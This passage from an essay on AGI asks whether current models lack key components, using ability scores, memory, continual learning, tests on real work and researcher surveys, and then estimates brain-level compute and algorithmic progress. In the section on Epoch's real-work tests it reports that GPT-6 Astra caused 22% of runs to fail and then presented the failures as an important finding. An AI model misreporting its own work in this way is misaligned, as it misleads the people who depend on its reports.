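Prove2Me coordinated agents that could already do the mathematics. The integration view of AGI rests on the broader assumption that existing models and tools already supply every ability a well-educated adult has, or come close enough.

### Ten abilities and their scores

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists abilities that can be used to check whether a component is still missing. The list comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of statistics on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each of the ten broad abilities counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one version of the theory has 16 abilities, and the definition omits six physical or sensory ones.

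| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a word problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
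| Long-term memory storage | Name a person met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, or avoid making up facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two invented words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

People judge by hand whether a model can do each task, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that these graders may disagree. The 57% describes the AI of 2025, because Hendrycks and colleagues scored only these two models. Results from other benchmarks can't easily be converted into a score for the models of late 2026, because those benchmarks don't cover the same list.

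*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with fixing its list in advance, so that developers cannot choose only the tests that suit their system. It adds that the definition requires a system to cover ten areas but does not require its abilities to transfer to unfamiliar conditions.

GPT-4 scored zero on four abilities and GPT-5 on only one. Developers trained GPT-5 on images and sound, and used reward training to improve its reasoning. So a zero can mean that developers haven't yet worked on an ability, rather than that nobody knows how to produce it.

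Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, use this kind of reasoning to estimate how much work remains. They distinguish ordinary engineering from "standard breakthroughs", such as the first reasoning models, and from paradigm shifts, such as the pretrained transformer. They argue that ordinary engineering should be enough to close most of the gaps, because scores were already rising quickly. On part of a spatial reasoning test, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, compared with 88.9% for people. On a spatial navigation test, the two models scored 38.8% and 59.7%.

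Khoja and Hiscott's case is weaker for intuitive physics. The best models of 2025 did only slightly better than chance at telling whether a video was physically plausible, so Khoja and Hiscott had no trend to extend and rely on the hope that general progress will help. They expect memory storage to require one standard breakthrough. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, put the chance of a public model scoring above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030.

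### Whether notes count as memory

GPT-5 scores zero for storage, even though some chatbots remember their users' preferences. Hendrycks and colleagues call such features "capability contortions", which use a system's strength to cover for a weakness. Developers can put months of records into the text a model is processing, but this is expensive and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated context. A search tool can fetch a document, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't consider looking up facts a substitute for a memory that keeps changing with experience.

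Critics reply that this line is arbitrary. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, which could also count as using skill with language to cover for weak reasoning, yet GPT-5 got credit for the answers it reached that way. High cost doesn't disqualify a method either, since training a language model is also very expensive. If AGI turns out to be a system of several parts, a test that switches some of them off doesn't measure that system.

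The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a similar argument about people in 1998. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. They argued that the notebook is part of his memory because he always carries it, consults it easily and trusts what it contains. By that standard, a model's notes would count as part of its memory only if it consulted them without a reminder and could find the right one. The definition partly matches this standard, because one of its storage tasks requires a system to apply a user's corrections "unprompted over time". But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the definition doesn't specify whether performance in response to prompts is enough in general.

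Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters. That module would also be an added part, so the dispute is more about what the memory has to do than whether engineers may add one. Notes can preserve an address or a rule for formatting a balance sheet, but probably not the feel for a craft.

The choice has little effect on the simple total. Full marks for storage would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 67%. If a search tool also recovered the four points GPT-5 lost for making up facts, the score would be 71%.

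The choice matters far more if a severe weakness drags down everything else. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the plain average of the scores *s* with

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

When *p* is 1, this is the plain average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. A system with 100% in one ability and 4% in another scores 52% when *p* is 1, 20% as *p* approaches 0 and about 8% when *p* is −1. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* between −1 and 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. GPT-5's published total is 57%.

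Putting different marks for storage into the same formula gives these results for GPT-5:

| Credit for external memory | Storage score | Plain average | Fourati's measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 58% | 24% |
| Partial | 30% | 61% | about 55% |
| Full | 100% | 68% | about 62% |

Most of the loss therefore comes from a single zero. Fourati's formula doesn't work with an exact zero for some values of *p*, so he replaces it with one millionth of full marks. If GPT-5 scored 1% for storage, its result at *p* = 0 would rise from 16% to about 39%, although a system that stores 1% of what it should is hardly more useful than one that stores nothing. The measure exaggerates the difference between no memory and a very poor one. Even so, high marks in mathematics can't make up for forgetting a client's instructions overnight.

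Whether GPT-5 lacked a component therefore depends on whether one accepts external memory. If one does, GPT-5 had ten abilities at uneven levels, most of which needed further development.

### The case for a missing algorithm

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks something more basic than memory is missing. In his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom* and earlier writings, he argues that human-level intelligence depends on a learning algorithm that AI researchers haven't discovered. He cites the brain as evidence that this algorithm exists. In his view, the cortex starts with almost no knowledge of the world and uses roughly the same learning procedure across most of its surface, while older parts of the brain supply inborn drives. That procedure would explain how people can master subjects that didn't exist when the brain evolved, such as quantum physics.

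Byrnes argues that language models get most of their ability from imitating text by people who had already worked things out. Humans had no such text to learn from when, over thousands of years and with much the same brains, they invented farming, writing and science. He breaks this process into generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them without limit. A scaffold could have a model attempt all three, but the process will stall if the model can't learn deeply from the results. More chips wouldn't solve this either, and he expects the right algorithm to need surprisingly little compute.

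The mathematical discoveries of 2026 are the most obvious objection to Byrnes's view, since they went beyond imitation. A defender can answer that mathematics has unusually reliable checks. Developers also had to train the models on their successes, whereas a mathematician learns from a proof while writing it.

A different reply, from the cultural account, is that no individual invented farming, writing and science, so human history is evidence of what a large population with shared records can do, not of what one person's learning algorithm can do. A fair comparison would need many agents with a common store of results and a long time to add to it. But chimpanzees also live in groups and have much the same kind of cortex, and they never began this process. This is a difficulty for Byrnes as well as for the cultural account, because it suggests that a good learning algorithm isn't enough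 without more brain capacity or better ways of learning from others.

His position is hard to refute by showing that language models can do more things, since the missing algorithm might still be needed for something they can't yet do. A better test would be to compare how long people and models with notes keep improving at the same work.

### Continual learning in 2026

Continual learning means learning from experience after the main training has ended and retaining what was learned. The direct method is to keep adjusting the model's parameters, but adjustments that store something new can also damage what the network learned earlier. Hendrycks and colleagues mention one way to limit this damage, a LoRA adapter, which is a small set of additional parameters that developers train while leaving the original ones unchanged. For an 8,192 by 8,192 table of parameters, a typical adapter might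 use two thin tables with about 262,000 numbers in total, so developers would train those instead of the 67 million in the original table.

In 2025 researchers at MIT tried a method called SEAL, in which a model writes its own study material about a passage and then trains on it. When the model later answered questions without seeing the passage, it got 47.0% right, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Parameter updates can therefore store new facts, but SEAL didn't prevent forgetting. As the model learned more passages, it did worse on the earlier ones.

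The indirect method leaves the parameters fixed and gives the model a record of its experience. In July, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, a test of learning from experience in which a model plays the complex board game *Earthborne Rangers* repeatedly. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the brief and tracks AI progress, initially found little evidence that models learned from their mistakes.

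That changed within months. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs, and that they improve almost as much as people do. Outside testers can't retrain these models between games, so the improvement presumably comes from text the models carry forward. If so, models can learn at least this much from practice without a new learning algorithm that updates their parameters. But earlier models didn't improve substantially, which suggests that the improvement depends on better training and not just on having a place to keep notes.

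Ten playthroughs of a board game are also too few to show whether a model with notes would keep improving over hundreds of hours of play. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe results on *Slay the Spire*, a card-based strategy game familiar to models from their training. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 98% of games at the basic difficulty but only 17% at the highest, where the best human players win an estimated 85%. At the highest difficulty of a sequel released in 2026, it won 35%, compared with about 95% for top players. Those players have presumably practised for hundreds of hours.

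If a learning algorithm is missing, AI might help to find it. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could invent a training technique as good as one from a human paper that the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The models' best techniques achieved 15% of its performance gain, even though the models ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. These are early results based on one technique, but they suggest that researchers can't yet rely on models to find a missing algorithm.

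### Real work at Epoch

Tests of separate abilities may miss what a model needs to combine them in a job. In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee, and got one attempt without human help. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

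*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that 65% is the share of requirements that a model's work met, not the share of jobs that models could do, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every submission. The requirements that models met may also have been the easier ones.

In November, Epoch published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). It found that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of general capabilities. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

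Some of the failures look like gaps in knowledge or practice. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included too much information, despite having many examples to follow. More training on design might fix this. Epoch had already dropped a simpler chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates this step.

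Failures of judgement are stronger evidence that a component is missing. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. In November, models still tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important results. A scaffold can make a model write a second draft, but the models also preferred their own output to better human work. If a model can't identify the better draft, revising its work or having the same model review it may not help.

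The ability to judge one's own work may therefore plausibly be a missing component. But it may instead be a skill that developers have trained less than mathematics, because no program can check whether a research question is interesting. The 17-point gap between two models with similar general capabilities supports the second explanation. The rise from 65% for Fable 5.1 to 82% for Fable 5.2 also supports it, if the October and November scores are comparable.

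Freelance work shows a similar mixture of progress and failure. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web applications, that an agent completes at least as well as a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent completed 2.5% when the test began and that Fable 5 later completed 15.8%. The testers had also improved the scaffolds, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the model.

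### What surveys of researchers can show

In the best-known survey on this question, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the survey in March 2025 in a panel's report on the future of AI research.

The survey had 475 respondents. About two thirds worked in universities and a fifth in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. They chose to take part, so they may not represent AI researchers in general. They also answered before most of the reasoning models and agents of 2025 and 2026 existed.

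The result is evidence that many researchers doubted compute alone would be enough, but it doesn't show what they thought was missing. Both Byrnes and someone who expects AGI to come from joining models to memory and tools could call scaling unlikely to work. The phrase "current AI approaches" is also vague, and respondents might have disagreed about whether it covers reward training or a language model with a calculator.

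Small differences in wording can change the answers by decades. In late 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that, by 2047, unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When they were asked about machines being able to do every occupation, the year was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two answers should have been much closer.

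More recent opinions also depend on the definition. In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI at work, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026). He defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. This requires more skill than a well-educated adult has, but leaves out much of what people do in their jobs. He still found important areas in which the model fell well behind people, though no longer because of simple errors or invented facts. Mollick's view is one person's judgement after extensive use of the model, whereas most of the AAAI respondents were judging systems two years older.

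Researchers know which methods have failed in their own laboratories, including many whose failure was never published, so their doubts deserve some weight. But they have no special knowledge of methods that don't exist yet, and they may agree with each other because they had similar training or read the same few papers. A survey would be more useful if it had separate questions about larger training runs, better scaffolds around existing models and new learning methods. Respondents who think a component is missing would also name a task that systems without it will still fail two years from now.

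## Computing power: brain estimates, training runs and the case for new chips

The brain is the only known system that can do everything a well-educated adult does, so its computing power is a natural place to start estimating how much hardware AGI needs. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain at any mental task, given the right software. He thought there was less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP per second would be needed.

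Carlsmith compares estimating the brain's computing power to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. The count shows how many bricks are enough, but a better design might use fewer.

### How researchers estimate the brain's computing power

Carlsmith puts the most trust in a method that counts signals between neurons. Neurons send brief electrical pulses, called spikes, to one another across connections called synapses. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and he estimates that a typical neuron spikes between 0.1 and 1 times per second. Across all the synapses, that makes between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes per second. If imitating the effect of each one takes between 1 and 100 FLOP, the whole brain needs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks this range plausibly covers learning too. He expects the brain's other chemical and electrical signals to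 add little, because most are slower, less precise or less common.

A second method is to take a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do and scale up. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the work of the retina with 10⁹ calculations per second. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. This gives between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the whole brain.

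Carlsmith also applies the method to vision. A neural network can sort a photograph into one of 1,000 categories with about 10⁹ FLOP, or 10¹⁰ FLOP per second at ten images per second. The visual cortex contains perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so if sorting photographs were all it did, the whole brain would need only 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP per second. But the visual cortex does much more. If sorting took up 1% of its capacity, and a network needed ten times the compute to sort as well as people do, the estimate would rise to between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

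A third method starts from the brain's energy use. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can also perform at most that many FLOP per second. Carlsmith only briefly discusses a fourth method, based on how much neurons communicate.

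| Method | FLOP per second for the whole brain |
| --- | --- |
| Counting spikes | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Scaling up Moravec's retina estimate | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Scaling up neural networks that imitate the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Energy limit | At most about 7 × 10²¹ |

The two retina estimates differ so much because they are based on different tasks. Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, but it also anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light. The newer networks predict the signals the retina sends, so they capture more of its work, but they may use far more compute than the task requires.

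The same uncertainty affects the count of spikes. One research group needed a deep neural network to imitate a single neuron closely, and simulating a whole brain this way would take about 10²¹ FLOP per second. But neurons are noisy and often redundant, so a program might not need to imitate each one. Neuroscientists can't yet settle this, because they can't reliably record all of a neuron's inputs and outputs while an animal is behaving normally.

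### Comparing a lifetime with a training run

Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain therefore performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of 30. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses 100 times as much, but this ratio depends on the estimate for the brain.

| Brain's FLOP per second | Total over 30 years | A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, by comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 10,000 times as much |
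| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 100 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | The same |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | One ten-thousandth |

Meta used 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP to train the largest Llama 2 model in 2023. By the central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain, that is nearly a human lifetime's worth of compute. The model was still nowhere near the level of a well-educated adult. Either the brain does more computation than that estimate, or it learns more from each operation, or it starts learning from a better initial state.

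The comparison leaves out evolution, which gives humans the better start. The human genome has about three billion letters, which take up 750 megabytes at two bits each. The parameters of the largest Llama 2 model take up 140 gigabytes at the usual precision. Genes therefore can't pass on nearly as much detailed knowledge as a large model contains, but they could specify an excellent way of learning, along with the drives that make a baby pay attention to faces and speech.

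People also learn from much less text than language models do. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day for 30 years takes in about 1/4,500 as many words as Llama 2's training text contains. The eyes supply far more data, roughly ten million bits per second, but this can't be the main reason people need so little text, because people who are blind from birth also become well-educated adults.

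The comparison also leaves out energy. A brain uses about 5.3 megawatt-hours in 30 years. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 700 watts. If a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP used 40% of the chips' capacity, they would consume about 49 gigawatt-hours, or about 9,000 times as much as the brain, though the developer could then copy the model without repeating the training.

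Memory may be a tighter limit than arithmetic. One H100 calculates as fast as a brain by Carlsmith's central estimate, but it has only 80 gigabytes of memory. Storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take 1,250 of these chips.

### What a larger training run buys

The scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 gives some idea of what developers get for more compute. With the values they estimated, it is

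*L* = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28.

*L* is the average prediction error, which researchers call the loss. As before, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large *N* and *D* became. The term containing *N* is the loss due to the network's limited size, and the term containing *D* is the loss due to limited training text.

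For a network with Llama 2's 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.15 = 1.92. Ten times the parameters and text would take 100 times the compute and lower the loss to about 1.81, roughly halving the part that developers can remove. Halving that part again would take another factor of 100. A 2024 re-analysis corrected the exponents to about 0.35 and 0.37, which means the removable part falls slightly faster as compute grows.

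A small fall in loss may still matter a great deal. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models after pretraining, the text-prediction stage of training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers this stage the main source of a model's intelligence. He describes developers' other methods as mostly ways of "harnessing" that intelligence (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Cotra and Denain (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. This means the typical probability that the models gave to the correct token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

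OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, so it can't show whether compute or better methods caused the change. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wishes OpenAI had plotted loss against training compute. The chart also measures loss on a small sample of OpenAI's own code, so the figures may not hold for other kinds of text.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable. He infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reward training and other work after pretraining. In similar data that Anthropic released in December, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities (Radar Digital,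 *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026).

These results show that a formula for loss can't predict when a model will match a well-educated adult. Compute could still be important, since reward training uses it too.

### The case that compute decides

Moravec argued in 1998 that AI had progressed slowly for decades because researchers' computers had less power than an insect's nervous system. He multiplied his estimate for the retina by about 100,000 to get 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the brain, and predicted that cheap machines would reach this level in the 2020s. He was about right, since by 2020, when Carlsmith wrote, a graphics chip that cost around $10,000 could do up to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Human-level software hadn't arrived by then, but language models improved dramatically as chips of this class became common.

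Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* concludes from the history of several fields that developers should rely on search and learning, which keep improving as compute grows. Chess programmers spent years encoding what grandmasters know, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 searched enormous numbers of positions. In speech recognition, statistical methods that needed more computation outperformed programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. The same happened in image recognition.

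His conclusion poses a difficulty for the cultural-knowledge argument. Sutton wants machines that can discover things as people do and warns against building in what people have already discovered. Language models partly fit his lesson because they learn from data with a simple, general method, but most of that data records what people have already discovered. The mathematics that models produced in 2026, after reward training on their own attempts, fits his lesson better.

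In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used Carlsmith's figures to forecast when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her report uses several "biological anchors", which are estimates of compute based on biology. The smallest is the 10²⁴ FLOP a human brain performs during childhood and youth. The largest, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, is an estimate of the computation in every nervous system since neurons evolved. It is calculated by multiplying about 10²⁵ FLOP per second, the assumed total for all animals alive at any one time, by a billion years.

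She gave most weight to anchors between these extremes, which assume that the model needs about as much compute to run as a brain but learns as inefficiently as a neural network. The training compute is then the model's FLOP per second, multiplied by the number of examples it needs and the seconds it takes to learn from each one. For example, a hypothetical model that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and needs 10¹³ examples would take 10²⁸ FLOP to train if each example lasted a second. If feedback on each example came only after ten days, training would take nearly 10³⁴ FLOP.

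Cotra's median date in 2020 was around 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040. In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a future AI will use its compute differently from a brain, so the brain's consumption is a poor guide to what the AI will need. Cotra allowed for better methods by assuming that the compute required would fall over time. But if one new method can cut the requirement by a factor of 1,000, the anchors are consistent with a very wide range of dates.

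Jacob Cannell, a programmer who writes about AI and the brain, offers a biological reason to expect compute to matter. In his 2015 essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, he argues that the brain consists mostly of general learning machinery, which experience shapes for particular tasks. In one piece of evidence, surgeons rerouted signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, and that part began to respond to visual patterns. On Cannell's view, humans have an enlarged primate brain, a longer period of learning, and language. So an artificial general learner should become more capable as developers enlarge it and train it for longer.

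Cannell thus accepts the premise that human and ape brains differ mainly in degree, and he gives culture an important role. But his account doesn't imply that integration is the remaining problem, because a large enough learner would do most of the integrating itself.

Size alone seems too weak to explain the gap between humans and apes, though. A human brain has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, and in the scaling law, tripling the parameters reduces the loss from limited size by only 31%. Brains aren't language models, so this is only a hint that the extra capacity either crossed some threshold or became far more valuable once there was a culture to learn from.

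### How much comes from better methods

Algorithmic progress means getting the same ability from less compute through better methods or data. To measure it, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as

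*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*.

Here *k* is the gain from more compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way gave a *k* of about 0.168. With that value, *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and *e* to the power 1.77 is about 6. So each year developers needed roughly a sixth as much compute as the year before to reach the same capability.

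The leading models improved by 0.55 units a year. If better methods contributed about 0.30 of that, more compute contributed the other 0.25, which would require training compute to grow about 4.5-fold a year, close to the actual growth of about fourfold for notable models. By this estimate, methods account for slightly more than half of the progress. But Ho and colleagues consider anything from no efficiency gain to a 50-fold yearly gain possible, because different families of Meta's models gave very different values of *k*.

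More recent statements emphasise methods. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress to them. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Radar Digital reports that he credited rapid algorithmic progress. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says the figure includes reward training as well as pretraining. Vladimir Nesov replied there that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

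*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) questions whether such gains come from better methods at all. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach's group retrained small networks with and without the main inventions of that period, they could account for less than a tenfold gain.

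The researchers explain the gap by scale. The most important invention was the transformer, which largely replaced the LSTM, a network that processes text one token at a time. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the compute developers used in 2023, the researchers estimate an efficiency gain of about 350-fold from the change. A developer with a small compute budget would have gained little from it.

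The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline. If developers train the same improved kind of transformer with more compute every year, its efficiency seems to rise by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so by that comparison the rate of progress is zero. But the largest networks in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figure for 2023 is a very long extrapolation.

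Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, also worked at a small scale. They trained networks with every combination of public methods and public text collections from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better text made training 12 times more efficient, and better network design made it 3.7 times more efficient. The combined gain is about 44-fold, or less than twofold a year, far below the sixfold estimate. They think the main benefit of better designs was to make very large training runs possible, a benefit that small experiments can't show.

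The gain from text came from collecting more of the Web and using better filters to select the useful parts. Researchers count this as algorithmic progress, but it also improves a model's access to what people have written, which makes it relevant to the argument about culture.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks scale distorts the usual estimates only slightly, because companies probably compare each new model with a recent one. In his invented example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP and the next with 3 × 10²⁵, and the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the new model. The new methods therefore look about 3.3 times as efficient, but with compute fixed at 10²⁵ they might be only 2.5 times as efficient. The distortion could still add up over many years, because companies that compare each model only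 with the last one don't measure how older inventions would perform without the growth in compute.

### Finding methods also takes compute

The division between compute and methods is even harder to draw because researchers find methods by running experiments. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, explains in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that developers want to be sure of their methods before they pay for a large run. Epoch AI estimates that most of the compute OpenAI used for research in 2024 went into experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of the models it released. So a model that took little compute to train may depend on a lot of earlier compute that isn't counted as part of its training.

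Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Ten times as much labour and compute speeds up progress tenfold, but ten times as much labour with the same compute speeds it up only 3.5-fold, because the new researchers have to wait for chips to test their ideas. The evaluation organisation METR attributed 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI doing part of the work. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have bought more research compute to use that extra labour, and that counting this compute separately brings AI's share below 50%.

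*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds the yearly growth of research compute and research staff on a logarithmic scale, weighting each by its share of research costs. Compute spending grows 3.7-fold a year and makes up about two thirds of those costs. The sum is 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15, and compute contributes about three quarters of it. If experiments drive most algorithmic progress, some of the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues credit to methods is an indirect effect of compute.

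The accounting can also mislead in the other direction. As chips become faster and training runs spread over more of them, engineers have to work hard just to keep the chips busy. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* observes that the usual figures don't show this work. If chips are as busy as last year but the training run is larger, the figures show growth in compute and no progress in software.

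Better judgement about which experiments to run would reduce the need for research compute. Suppose an AI chose experiments so well that it needed half as much compute as human experts to reach the same result. In Tadepalli's model, that would have the same effect as doubling research compute, and would speed up progress by about 37%.

The need for experiments would then limit progress less than it does now. But such an AI would have taken a lot of compute to train and develop, and its skill as a researcher would lie partly in using compute better, so the contributions of compute and research skill couldn't be separated into a single percentage.

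### Chips that work on a different principle

None of this shows that AGI needs a new kind of chip. The main argument for one starts from the energy used to move data. In an ordinary computer, the parameters sit in a separate memory and move to the processor whenever it needs them. The engineer Mark Horowitz estimated in 2014 that fetching a number from such a memory took well over 100 times as much energy as multiplying it. In the brain, the synapses that store what has been learned also take part in using it.

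Moving data also takes time. To generate one token for one user, the largest Llama 2 needs 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, which two H100s could do in 0.07 milliseconds. But they have to read all 140 gigabytes of parameters, which takes about 21 milliseconds, or 300 times as long. Companies reduce the waste by serving many users at once, so each reading of the parameters produces many tokens.

Some designers put the memory on the chip itself. IBM's NorthPole, which its engineers described in 2023, stores all its data this way and was 25 times as energy-efficient as a comparable graphics chip at recognising images. However, it holds only 224 megabytes. Llama 2 would need more than 150 of these chips, even with each parameter compressed to four bits. Cerebras makes a chip the size of a dinner plate with 44 gigabytes of memory, enough for the compressed model. Training a model takes several times as much memory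 as running it, so these designs help most with running models that are already trained.

Neuromorphic chips imitate the spikes of biological neurons. An artificial neuron on such a chip sends a pulse only when its inputs reach a threshold, which saves energy when few neurons are active at a time. But most language models use a large share of their parameters for every token, so there is less energy to save. Spikes also make training harder. The standard method calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the error, but a slight change usually doesn't alter whether a neuron fires. Researchers get around this with approximations.

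A chip that resembles the brain isn't necessarily as efficient as the brain. Intel's Hala Point, a neuromorphic system from 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and uses up to 2,600 watts. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would need about 194,000 watts, nearly 10,000 times as much as a brain. Hala Point's neurons can work faster than biological ones, which narrows the gap, but it would still be large.

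Saving energy is a fairly weak reason to develop new chips. An H100 uses 35 times as much power as a brain, but at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs seven cents an hour, plus cooling. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, the cost of electricity wouldn't prevent anyone from running an AI that does a skilled person's job. Energy would become a serious limit if companies wanted to run many millions of copies, or if the brain's computing power is near the top of his range of estimates.

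### Are present chips close to their limit?

In December 2025, the computer scientist Tim Dettmers argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that people who expect AGI forget that computation is physical. As transistors shrink, arithmetic becomes more efficient faster than moving data over a distance does. In his view, graphics chips stopped improving much in performance for their cost around 2018, and later gains came from one-time improvements such as storing numbers with fewer bits. Since steady gains in ability require exponentially more resources, he expected scaling to stop producing gains within a year or two.

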